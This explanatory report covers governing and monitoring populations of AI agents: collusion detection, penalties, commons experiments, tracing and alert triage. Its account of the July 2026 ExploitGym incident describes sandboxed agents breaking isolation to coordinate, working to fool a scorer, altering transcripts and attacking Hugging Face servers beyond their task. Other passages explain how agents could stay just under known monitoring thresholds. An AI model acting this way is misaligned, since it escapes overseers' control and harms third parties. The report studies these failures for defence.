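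In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, a statement with all its parts is a rule, and one without an "or else" (a sanction for breaking it) is only a norm. An instruction such as "do not collude" in an agent's prompt is therefore a norm, because it has no "or else". Researchers who work on agents usually call both norms.

An outsider cannot observe whether a firm decides "independently", just as an outsider could not observe the beliefs that FIPA-ACL required, so the condition in the table tests for a measurable market pattern instead. As a result, a firm that specialises only because it makes one product more cheaply may receive a warning, while firms that collude without producing the pattern do not.

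### The governance graph

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues assemble such rules into a governance graph, a published list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. Before the firms make any decisions, the system issues a file containing the graph, the fines, the conditions for recovery and the procedure for choosing a penalty.

| State | How a firm enters it | Consequence |
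|---|---|---|
| Active | At the start, or after recovering | None |
| Warning | The detector finds signs of collusion | A public notice |
| Fined | The signs continue | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 |
| Suspended | Coordination persists | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds |
| Credited | A fined firm uses a credit from earlier clean rounds | A short rehabilitation before returning to active |

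The detector checks for four signs: firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time, firms' outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It uses fixed calculations instead of a language model, so the same data always give the same result.

A separate program, the enforcer, applies the penalties. It can take only the actions listed in the published rules file, and it records each one in a log that it can add to but not rewrite. Each entry links the penalty to the rule, the evidence and a hash of the file, so an auditor can check whether the enforcer fined a firm under the published rules or under a version that somebody changed later.

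The graph has only five states because each additional state or move could create a loophole and would make the system harder to understand. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also wanted few constraints, but their reason was to leave the agents more freedom.

### When a fine deters

Suppose a firm expects to earn *π*_N a round by competing and *π*_C by colluding. If it colludes, there is a probability *p* that the system detects and punishes it, at a cost of *S*. Its expected income from colluding is *π*_C − *pS*, which is no better than competing if

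*π*_C − *pS* ≤ *π*_N

Writing Δ*π* for the gain from collusion, *π*_C − *π*_N, and rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

The market in the experiment has two firms and two products. For each product, the price in dollars is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity that both firms make. The first firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. Each firm can compete in both products, or the firms can divide the market so that each makes only its cheaper one:

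| Per round | Competing | Dividing the market |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's output of its cheaper product | 46.7 | 60 |
| Each firm's output of its dearer product | 26.7 | 0 |
| Price of each product | $63.33 | $70 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 |

The competing column shows the Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output. Each firm earns $23.33 a unit on 46.7 units and $13.33 a unit on 26.7 units, compared with $30 a unit on 60 units when the firms divide the market. Division earns each firm about $356 more a round, while customers pay 10.5% more and buy 18% less.

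A fine of 35% of the collusive profit is $630, so it deters collusion only if the probability of detection is at least 356/630, or about 56%. At the 75% rate, the fine is $1,350 and the threshold falls to 26%. At the 100% rate, the threshold is 20%.

These thresholds treat each round separately, so they overstate how well the system deters collusion. The first detection leads only to a warning, and a $630 fine cancels less than two rounds of gains. A firm that colludes for five rounds before paying its first fine is still $1,148 ahead. Suspension is a much stronger deterrent. A suspended firm loses five rounds of competitive profit, or $7,222, which would deter collusion even if the probability of suspension were only 5% a round.

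Mistaken fines weaken deterrence too, because they reduce the reward for competing honestly. If the system wrongly fines competing firms in 10% of rounds at the 35% rate, they lose about $51 a round on average. The detection rate needed to deter collusion then rises from 56% to 64%.

The condition also assumes that the agent is trying to maximise profit after fines, as the agents in the experiment were instructed to do. An agent instructed to win market share at any cost might ignore fines until its owner noticed them.

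### Enforcement against a written prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each: no governance, a written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts, and the governance graph. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs. They could not send each other messages, but they saw the market's history and kept notes between rounds.

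The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far its specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level. A complete division of the market scores 4, or "severe".

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Mean score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

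The written prohibition listed the banned behaviour, including market division, and warned that someone might be monitoring the agents. Its effect depended on the model. The mean score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. The governance graph lowered the score in all six configurations.

The graph seems to have worked more by correcting firms than by deterring them in advance, since the enforcer acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. On average, the first penalty took effect in about the fifth round. That delay is tolerable in a market that runs for many rounds, but not where the first offence could empty a customer's account.

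It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. Firms under the graph received a notice every round with their current status and advice to diversify across products. Specialisation was one of the measured outcomes, so the repeated advice alone may have improved the scores. A fourth condition with the notices but no fines would have separated the two effects.

In a smaller experiment, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested a penalty without notices on two agents running DeepSeek-V3.1, which set prices over 300 rounds. On Garra's index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. Agents averaged 0.57 with no regulation, 0.24 with a warning in the prompt, and 0.08 with a financial penalty. The penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharging. Agents were never told the formula and saw only that their profits were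 lower. Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they had recognised a regulator.

Two other changes worked at least as well as the penalty. Different instructions, which mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, produced prices slightly below the competitive level without any regulation. Adding a third seller with random prices close to the competitive level pushed the agents' prices below the benchmark for the larger market. A marketplace with high prices might therefore do better to admit more sellers than to fine the ones it has. Garra ran each combination of instructions and regulation only seven times, so the ranking is tentative.

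Both experiments had only two competing agents, with no contracts and no private messages. Both also judged collusion by its results, although *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that collusion is defined by how agents would react to one another. In the market above, a firm could break a full division by making 20 units of the other firm's product and earn an extra $200 that round. In a cartel, the other firm would retaliate until breaking the division was no longer profitable. If it would not retaliate, the firms may have specialised without any strategy to sustain the division.

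A detector that uses only quantities cannot distinguish these cases. An operator could distinguish them by copying both agents into a simulation, making one break the pattern and watching how the other responds. Customers pay $70 either way, which may justify correcting the pattern without a test. But an operator should have evidence of retaliation before suspending a firm for collusion.

### Agents that govern a shared resource

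The governance graph relies on an outside enforcer. Other researchers have tested whether agents can restrain themselves and one another when they share a resource that overuse would destroy.

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to that limit, so together the agents can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Each agent chooses its catch privately, then all the catches become public and the agents talk. If the stock falls below five tons, the fishery collapses.

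GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, keeping the resource alive for 12 months in 53.3% of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios. Many smaller models destroyed it in the first month. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. But when a greedy newcomer joined a group of four after three months, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%. In one run the others persuaded the newcomer to take less, but they had no way to force it to.

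The agents did much better with a prompt that asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) shows that this prompt also stated the largest catch that would not shrink the fish stock, so some of the improvement may have come from having that number rather than from moral reasoning.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents punish each other. Seven agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a common pool. The program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally. A contributed token returned only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed. Agents could join a group with sanctions, where a member could spend one token to take three from another member or to give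 one as a reward.

Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people in an earlier study, while OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. People in that study punished more often than they rewarded, but the language models did the reverse. Punishing uses up the punisher's own resources but benefits the whole group, so a self-interested agent prefers to let others do it. A central enforcer removes this problem, though someone still has to fund it.

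More reasoning does not always make agents less cooperative. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), agents in a GovSim fishery wrote their own laws as short programs. A checker ran each proposal on a copy of the fishery and rejected invalid ones. The agents then voted on the rest. If a law passed, the software applied it in every later round. Laws could cap catches, impose penalties, redistribute savings or remove a member.

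When the lake could feed all five agents, lawmaking raised the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving from 52.5% to 75%. This evidence is weak because the difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes. When the lake could eventually feed only four, the success rate was 2.5% with lawmaking and zero without it. Extended reasoning raised the rate to 27.5%, but at least one member was removed in every successful run. A starting reserve of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, and all five agents survived in 10 of those 11 successful runs.

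Agents often proposed laws to remove a member but rarely passed them. Rehm counts a run as successful if the agents expel someone in time, so this reluctance looks like failure. But an operator might prefer agents that refuse to expel each other and ask a person for help instead.

Rehm had agents vote on a law that would remove an agent, and varied only when the law took effect. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove at once, and 55% of the time when the removal would come in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not close the gap, even though most of them described the removal in their own words. An operator that lets agents revise their rules should therefore test each proposal under future conditions as well as present ones, and show the results to whoever approves it.

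All these agents operated under fairly equal rules, but many real agents will not. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives one agent the right to take everything left in the pool. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) adds elected leaders who publish agendas and can criticise one another's catches. Rehm notes that those leaders can only steer the discussion, since each agent still decides how much to take.

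### Fees, deposits and safety premiums

Some behaviour is harmless in small amounts and damaging in large ones. An agent can ask 50 suppliers for a price without causing harm, but sending them ten million requests may overload them. A ban would require someone to set a limit between the two, whereas a fee makes the agent's owner pay for each request.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest very small taxes on interactions between agents. At a hundredth of a cent per message, the shopper would pay half a cent for its 50 messages, and the other agent would pay $1,000 for its 10 million. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such taxes have downsides. For example, the taxes would also discourage useful messages, such as the extra questions that the booking agent should have asked before it bought a ticket from the wrong airport.

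Tomašev and colleagues also propose a fee for adding information to a shared database. Repetitive entries make searches slower and less accurate for everyone, so an agent would pay more for an entry that largely duplicated verified ones, such as one that was 95% redundant. But independent confirmation, which a population needs to catch errors, also looks redundant. They acknowledge that some redundancy can be desirable, so the fee would have to vary with the task.

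One proposal would require a deposit for high-stakes work. The agent's owner would place money in escrow before the agent accepted a task, and would lose it if an independent AI overseer verified that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The money would go to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. Unlike a fine, a deposit can be collected even if the owner disappears.

The deterrence condition gives the minimum deposit. If an agent could gain $300 by cheating and the overseer catches half of all cheats, the deposit has to be at least $600. Honest owners lose an average of $12 per task if the overseer wrongly confiscates 2% of these deposits, and they can't use the money while it is in escrow.

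Careful agents may also lose business to careless ones. Safety checks take time and computing power, and buyers who cannot tell the difference will choose the cheaper agent. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want safety certificates that let careful agents charge more. Suppose a check adds $2 to the cost of a task and removes a 1% chance of a $500 loss. The check is worth $5 to the buyer, so both sides gain if the agent charges $3 or $4 extra. But the buyer will pay this only if the certificate is more credible than TrustARC's were.

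These are proposals, and *Distributional AGI Safety* reports no experiments on them. Fees are probably the easiest to try, because an operator can charge them without deciding whether anyone has done wrong. Deposits and certificates depend on a judge that agents cannot fool or bribe.

### Whether agents should know how they are watched

Tomašev and colleagues would withhold the details of monitoring and oversight from every agent in the market. They expect advanced agents to find any fixed limit and stay just below it, so they want the conditions that trigger an intervention to be hidden and changeable, as in a financial audit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues instead treat the governance graph as a public contract, so that anyone can inspect the rules and check each penalty against them.

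The experiments do not settle the dispute. The governance graph's notices to firms named the kinds of behaviour it monitored but not the numerical thresholds, so the agents never had the chance to exploit fully published rules. Garra's hidden penalty also worked, but the agents had 300 rounds to learn from their profits, and a hidden penalty cannot deter an agent's first offence.

Firms in the market with two products could exploit a known limit on concentration. Economists measure concentration by adding the squares of the firms' market shares. For each product, the sum is 0.54 under competition and 1 when the firms divide the market completely. The governance graph's published parameters include a concentration limit of 0.65 for firms that want relief from a fine. If a detector used that limit as its only test, the firms could divide the market partway, so that each supplied 77% of its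 cheaper product instead of the competitive 64%. Each would earn about $1,618 a round, keeping almost half the gain from full collusion without triggering a fine.

Suppose instead that the operator draws a new limit between 0.55 and 0.75 each round. Firms at a concentration of 0.65 would then exceed the limit half the time. With a 35% fine, each would lose about $283 a round on average to gain $173, so this division would no longer pay. A slighter division, at a concentration of 0.57, would still pay because the gain is about $71 and the expected fine about $53. To deter it, the operator would need a higher fine as well as a varying limit.

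This works even if the firms know the range, the fine and the method of drawing the limit, as long as the current draw is secret. That requires much less secrecy than Tomašev and colleagues ask for, and the secret is easier to keep. An operator that hides its rules from agents must also hide them from the agents' owners, who could otherwise paste them into a prompt. Owners would then have to accept penalties under rules they had never seen.

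Before each round, the operator could combine the limit it has drawn with a random code and publish a hash of the two. It would reveal both after the round, so a fined firm could check that the operator had not invented the limit after the fact.

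## Monitoring the whole population

A fine deters only if someone detects the offence, and detection starts with records. When several agents contribute to one outcome, each agent's log covers only part of it, so an operator has to combine the logs before judging them. The operator also has to watch totals and patterns, because an action that is minor when one agent takes it can be serious when a thousand do.

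### From separate logs to one trace

Suppose the manufacturer's buying agent orders 500 units, but 5,000 arrive. The buying agent's log contains the order it sent, and the supplier's log contains a stock check and a delivery booking among thousands of other entries from the same day. To find the mistake, someone has to know which entries relate to that order.

A shared identifier solves this. When the task starts, the buyer's software generates a random trace ID and attaches it to every message. Each agent or tool that handles part of the work then records a span, an entry for one operation with its start and end times. The span also holds the trace ID and the identifier of the span that caused it, so the entries form a tree:

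| Span | Caused by | Operation | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Buying agent starts the order | Buyer |
| 2 | 1 | Buying agent calls the supplier's agent | Buyer |
| 3 | 2 | Supplier's agent handles the request | Supplier |
| 4 | 3 | Supplier's agent checks stock | Supplier |
| 5 | 3 | Supplier's agent books a delivery | Supplier |

If the quantity is 500 in span 3 and 5,000 in span 5, the supplier's agent made the mistake, perhaps by reading "units" as boxes of ten.

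Many monitoring tools share formats from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to operations such as creating an agent, invoking one and executing a tool. It has fields for the agent's name, version and identifier, for the conversation, and for both the model the software requested and the model that produced the response. An investigator needs both model fields because a vendor may serve a different version from the one a firm tested. The conventions still had "development" status in April 2026, so names may change.

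By default, these spans leave out messages and instructions, which can contain personal data. Developers have to opt in to record them. A buyer that does not opt in can see that its agent called the supplier's agent, but not how many units it asked for. One compromise is to keep the text in a restricted store and put only its hash in the trace, so that an investigator can confirm that nobody has changed the text.

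### Where the chain breaks

A trace continues from buyer to supplier only if the supplier's software passes the trace identifier on. A2A's guidance for businesses says clients and servers "should" do this through standard web headers. In a technical standard, "should" is a recommendation, so a supplier can comply with A2A and still start a new trace. The two companies could then match their records using the A2A task identifier, if both logged it.

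*A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes an optional traceability extension to A2A that goes further by having the supplier's agent return a list of its steps, each one a call to a tool or to another agent. If that other agent also supports the extension, its steps are nested inside the first list. This gives the buyer a view of the whole workflow, but the supplier is reporting on its own behaviour, and the buyer cannot tell whether the list is complete. A supplier may also be unwilling to reveal its subcontractors.

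Developers already sent trace identifiers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the protocol did not standardize the field names. If one program wrote `traceparent` and the next looked for the same name with a prefix, the trace broke between them. An MCP proposal, now final, specifies the field names and formats for software that passes trace information on, but does not require any software to do so.

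The July 2026 version of MCP makes the trace ID more important. It removes sessions, whose identifiers accompanied every call from one connection, and starts to phase out the protocol's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Analysts who grouped calls by session now need a trace ID or an identifier created by the application, such as a basket number. Duraphe objected in September 2026, in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, that MCP still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. Duraphe observes that most firms assume they could find out what an agent did and who authorised it, until an incident makes them try.

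Even a complete trace only partly shows who authorised an action, because it links each call to the call that caused it, not to a grant of authority. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents that run on clusters of servers, proposes sending the delegating user's identifier with the trace. This makes records easier to search, but any program along the way could change the identifier, so an auditor would still have to check it against the signed grants.

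Traces also follow only calls, so they would not have shown the file that spread the false contact list in the AI Village. To capture that kind of link, the shared store has to record every read and write of a file, with who made it and its trace ID.

### Records that agents cannot change

An agent that can write to its own log can alter it, by accident or deliberately. Software that the agent cannot control should therefore keep the log. For example, a gateway can copy every tool call to a store in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials.

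The store can also make later changes detectable by chaining its records together:

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *r*ₙ is the newest record, H is a hash function, and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the hash stored with the previous record. Changing any old record changes every hash after it. If the operator sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour, that party can detect a change to anything more than an hour old.

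The chain does not protect against a record that was false from the start. To detect one, an operator needs two independent records of the same event, such as the gateway's copy of a tool call and the tool's own log. A mismatch between them is worth investigating even if nobody knows which is wrong.

### 1,200 agents that should have worked alone

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string. Each agent had its own sandbox, and OpenAI intended it to have no contact with the others, but about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate.

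*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did. Two of the three investigators work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

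All the sandboxes fetched software packages from one internal server. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed traces of other agents on the server and left a request for help as a folder name. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings without breaking into anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject strings obtained this way. Much of the work on the board therefore went into fooling a check that OpenAI's test did not have.

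One agent became a coordinator. It had the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget, so the founder handed over its notes. The coordinator then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others.

The agents also made rules. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposed action, and shared items had owners. When the owner of one shared file stopped responding, another agent announced a countdown, received no veto, and restored the file from its own copy. The owner later returned and thanked it. Other agents followed the rules only in form. One gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes step and then went ahead. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.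 At least 19 published keys, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

On 10 July, an agent found exposed login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The next morning it found a way to read private files there. About 700 agents joined the attack, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many runs ended at the same moment for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

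OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted clues about the scorer. The motive affects what a monitor should look for, since a check for stolen answers would have missed agents that already had the answers.

Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. These findings could both be true if the monitors read a different copy from the one the agents altered. An independent record would have made this easy to check.

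Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed similar incidents, in which their own models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

### What to measure across a population

Nobody needed to read all 70,000 messages to notice that something unusual was happening. The board would have stood out on several simple measures, each of which Wijk and colleagues reconstructed afterwards:

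| Measure | On the message board |
|---|---|
| Message rate | From zero to 1,188 messages in three hours |
| Concentration | One agent sent about 10% of all assignments |
| Synchrony | On 11 July, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of agents on the board to over 90% |
| Network shape | 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that began with the coordinator |

An operator needs a baseline to interpret a message rate. For agents that should be isolated, the baseline is zero, so a single message should raise an alarm. For a marketplace that normally carries 10,000 messages an hour, the operator should set the limit from past data, because agents tend to send messages in bursts. If messages arrived independently, the hourly count would typically vary by only about √10,000 = 100, and 11,000 would be far outside the normal range.

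Counts should also distinguish minor events from serious ones, because the total can stay steady while serious events increase. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication was roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

The sum of squared shares, a measure of market concentration, can also measure how concentrated messages are among agents. If 1,200 agents each send an equal share of the assignments, the sum is 1/1,200, or about 0.0008. If one agent sends 10% and the other 1,199 split the remaining 90% equally, the sum is about 0.011, roughly 13 times as high. A company's official orchestrator would produce the same result, so an operator should compare the sum with what it would expect from the structure it designed.

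Synchrony can be visible in totals alone. Suppose each of *n* agents has an activity level that varies by σ from hour to hour, and the average correlation between two agents is *r*. The population's average activity then varies by

σ · √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) · *r*)

If each agent's activity has a standard deviation of σ, the average across 1,000 independent agents has a standard deviation of about 0.03σ, because individual ups and downs cancel out. If the correlation between agents is only 0.1, the figure is about 0.32σ, ten times as much. A weak tendency to act together, which would be hard to see in any pair of agents, therefore makes the total swing widely. The cause may be harmless, such as the start of the working day. Similarly, the market detector in the governance graph could not identify why firms had moved together from parallel changes in their output.

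To measure the network's shape, an operator can draw a link between two agents whenever one reads the other's output. If links form at random, agents stay in small separate groups until the average agent has about one link, which takes about 600 links for 1,200 agents. After that, a single large group starts to form. A message board can create a large group at once, because every agent that reads it is linked to every agent that posts. The operator can also recalculate the spectral radius from the cascade model as the links change, to see whether an error would now spread further than it would have last week.

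### Detecting new collective abilities

Some groups of agents may be able to do things that none of their members can do alone. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence could first emerge this way, in a network of agents with complementary skills. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups can solve, how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and any stable clusters of agents that exchange large amounts of data. Because general intelligence could emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, they recommend watching trends as well as fixed thresholds.

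A simple test of collective ability is

gain = *P*(group succeeds) − highest *P*(one member succeeds alone)

If the best member solves 5% of a set of tasks and the group solves 60%, the gain is 55 percentage points. The best member should have the same total computing budget as the group, as in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Otherwise, the gain may come only from the extra computing power.

The July incident suggests how such a gain can arise. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information that only the others could use, which a lone agent cannot do. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They ran no experiments to confirm this. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period that the researchers studied.

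Stable clusters are weaker evidence, because a team of coding agents working on the same project every day also forms a stable cluster with heavy traffic. An operator could use clusters to decide which groups to test, then measure the gain before concluding that a group has a new ability.

### Why most alarms are false

Any measure that triggers an alarm will sometimes do so for no good reason. Suppose a marketplace handles a million interactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector flags 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones:

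| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 | 989,906 |
| All interactions | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The detector sounds accurate, but fewer than 1% of its alerts are real. If *b* is the share of interactions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful ones it flags and *f* the share of harmless ones it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

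When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator dominates. At five minutes per alert, reviewing about 10,100 alerts a day takes 841 hours, the work of about 105 full-time reviewers. Each reviewer would see 96 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and on average fewer than one would be a real case.

A more sensitive detector would hardly change the workload or the amount of harm found, since even one that caught every harmful interaction would find only five more a day. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the alerts to about 1,095 and the reviewers to 11. But operators usually do this by raising the detector's threshold, which also lets more harm through. If sensitivity fell to 70%, the detector would miss 30 harmful interactions a day instead of five.

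Clear rules reduce the need to judge intent. If two agents are supposed to be isolated, any message between them breaks the rule, whatever its content. Detecting a violation then only requires checking the places where agents can leave messages, which in July 2026 included folder names.

Grouping alerts by trace also reduces the number of reviewers needed, because harmful interactions often occur together. Suppose the million interactions form 50,000 traces of 20 each, and all 100 harmful ones are in five traces. If reviewers open only traces with at least three alerts, they will almost certainly see all five. About 0.1% of the harmless traces, or 50, will also reach three alerts by chance. At an hour per trace, reviewing these 55 traces takes seven reviewers instead of 105.

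This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent, but an unusual, harmless task may trigger several in a row. The rule would also miss almost all harm done in a single interaction, such as one fraudulent payment, so large payments need their own check.

### Sampling and triage by AI

An operator also needs to know what its detector misses, which means reviewing some interactions that it did not flag. The chance that a random sample of *m* interactions includes at least one example of a problem with frequency *q* is

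1 − (1 − *q*)ᵐ

Random sampling is good at finding common faults, but it needs very large samples to find rare disasters reliably. If a problem affects 1% of interactions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If it affects one in 10,000, like the harmful interactions above, the same chance requires a sample of about 30,000. At five minutes per interaction, reviewing that sample would occupy more than 300 people for a day.

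Reviewers can improve on random sampling by sampling more heavily where trouble is likely. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. An agent that has been stuck for a long time and still has a large budget therefore deserves more attention than a random one.

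Sampling can also destroy traces. If a buyer and a supplier each independently keep a random 1% of their records, both will have a record of only one transaction in 10,000. The header that carries the trace ID includes a flag for whether earlier participants are keeping the trace, so that later ones can make the same choice. For high-stakes transactions, it is safer to keep everything until the outcome is known.

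Operators are likely to have AI models review many of the alerts. Suppose a second model examines the 10,094 alerts and passes on 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. People then receive about 585 alerts, which six reviewers can handle, but the two stages together miss about 14 harmful interactions a day instead of five. The reduction in workload depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first. If the second model also flags 30% of the first model's false alerts, people receive about 3,085 alerts and the operator needs about 32 reviewers.

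Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI in this way. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average were two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading without a break would need about 65 working years to finish. They had six days at OpenAI's offices, so they used about $400,000 in free computing credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

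These analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it was misleading them, although they noticed no specific lies. They checked what they could by hand, but the messages were so compressed that people struggled to understand them without a lot of context.

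The data also had gaps. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some agents also communicated outside the board, and the investigation did not cover events before 26 June or after 13 July. The main findings draw on both messages and transcripts, and the investigators could trace nearly all the messages to their authors. The finer percentages and the explanations of motive depend more on what the AI analysts selected.

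### Real alarms that people misjudged

A real alarm is useful only if someone understands it. OpenAI had three before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a fourth about a week afterwards:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The board's significance had still not reached incident leaders in early July |
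| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity crashed the package server, and responders found that agents had administrator access | OpenAI replaced the server and blocked the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's identity | OpenAI investigated, and connected the activity to Hugging Face a day later |

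In June, responders knew that agents were using the server as a message board. The detectors had worked, but staff treated each alarm as a separate technical fault. After they fixed the server in July, the agents still tended to seek each other out, and a new board appeared within two days of the restart. Reviewing earlier alarms alongside each new one would have helped, because three alarms in six weeks from the same kind of agent are much stronger evidence of this tendency than any one alarm.

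OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It has since extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It now pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule suits rare, serious alerts. In the marketplace example, about 210 alerts would arrive every half hour, and pausing for each unresolved one would close the market. OpenAI also reports that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but a test on a known incident measures the monitor's sensitivity, not how many false alarms it raises on an ordinary day.

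### Logs that organisations will not share

For several days in July, two companies each held part of the evidence about the same attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July, while following up its own alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the agents' storage account. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI learned of the breach only a week after it happened.

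The companies made the connection with a few credentials, a server name and an account name. Neither had to hand over its full logs. Organisations that are reluctant to share everything can therefore start with much less:

| What they share | What it can reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly totals | Surges and synchrony across firms | Volume of business |
| Identifiers from suspected incidents | The same agent or stolen credential at several firms | Which incidents a firm is investigating |
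| Traces without message content | The path an error took | Suppliers and internal design |
| Full messages and reasoning | Why the agents acted as they did | Trade secrets and personal data |

Firms can compare identifiers without publishing them. Each firm combines an identifier with a secret key that the group shares, then sends in only a hash of the two. If two hashes match, both firms have seen the same identifier. This protects long random credentials well, but account names and email addresses less well, because a member with the key can hash guesses and check for matches.

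Owners of logs stay silent mainly because a log may prove that they were at fault, and technical protection does not remove that risk. Even OpenAI, which invited the investigators in and gave them unredacted transcripts, let them publish only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some figures to protect its intellectual property.

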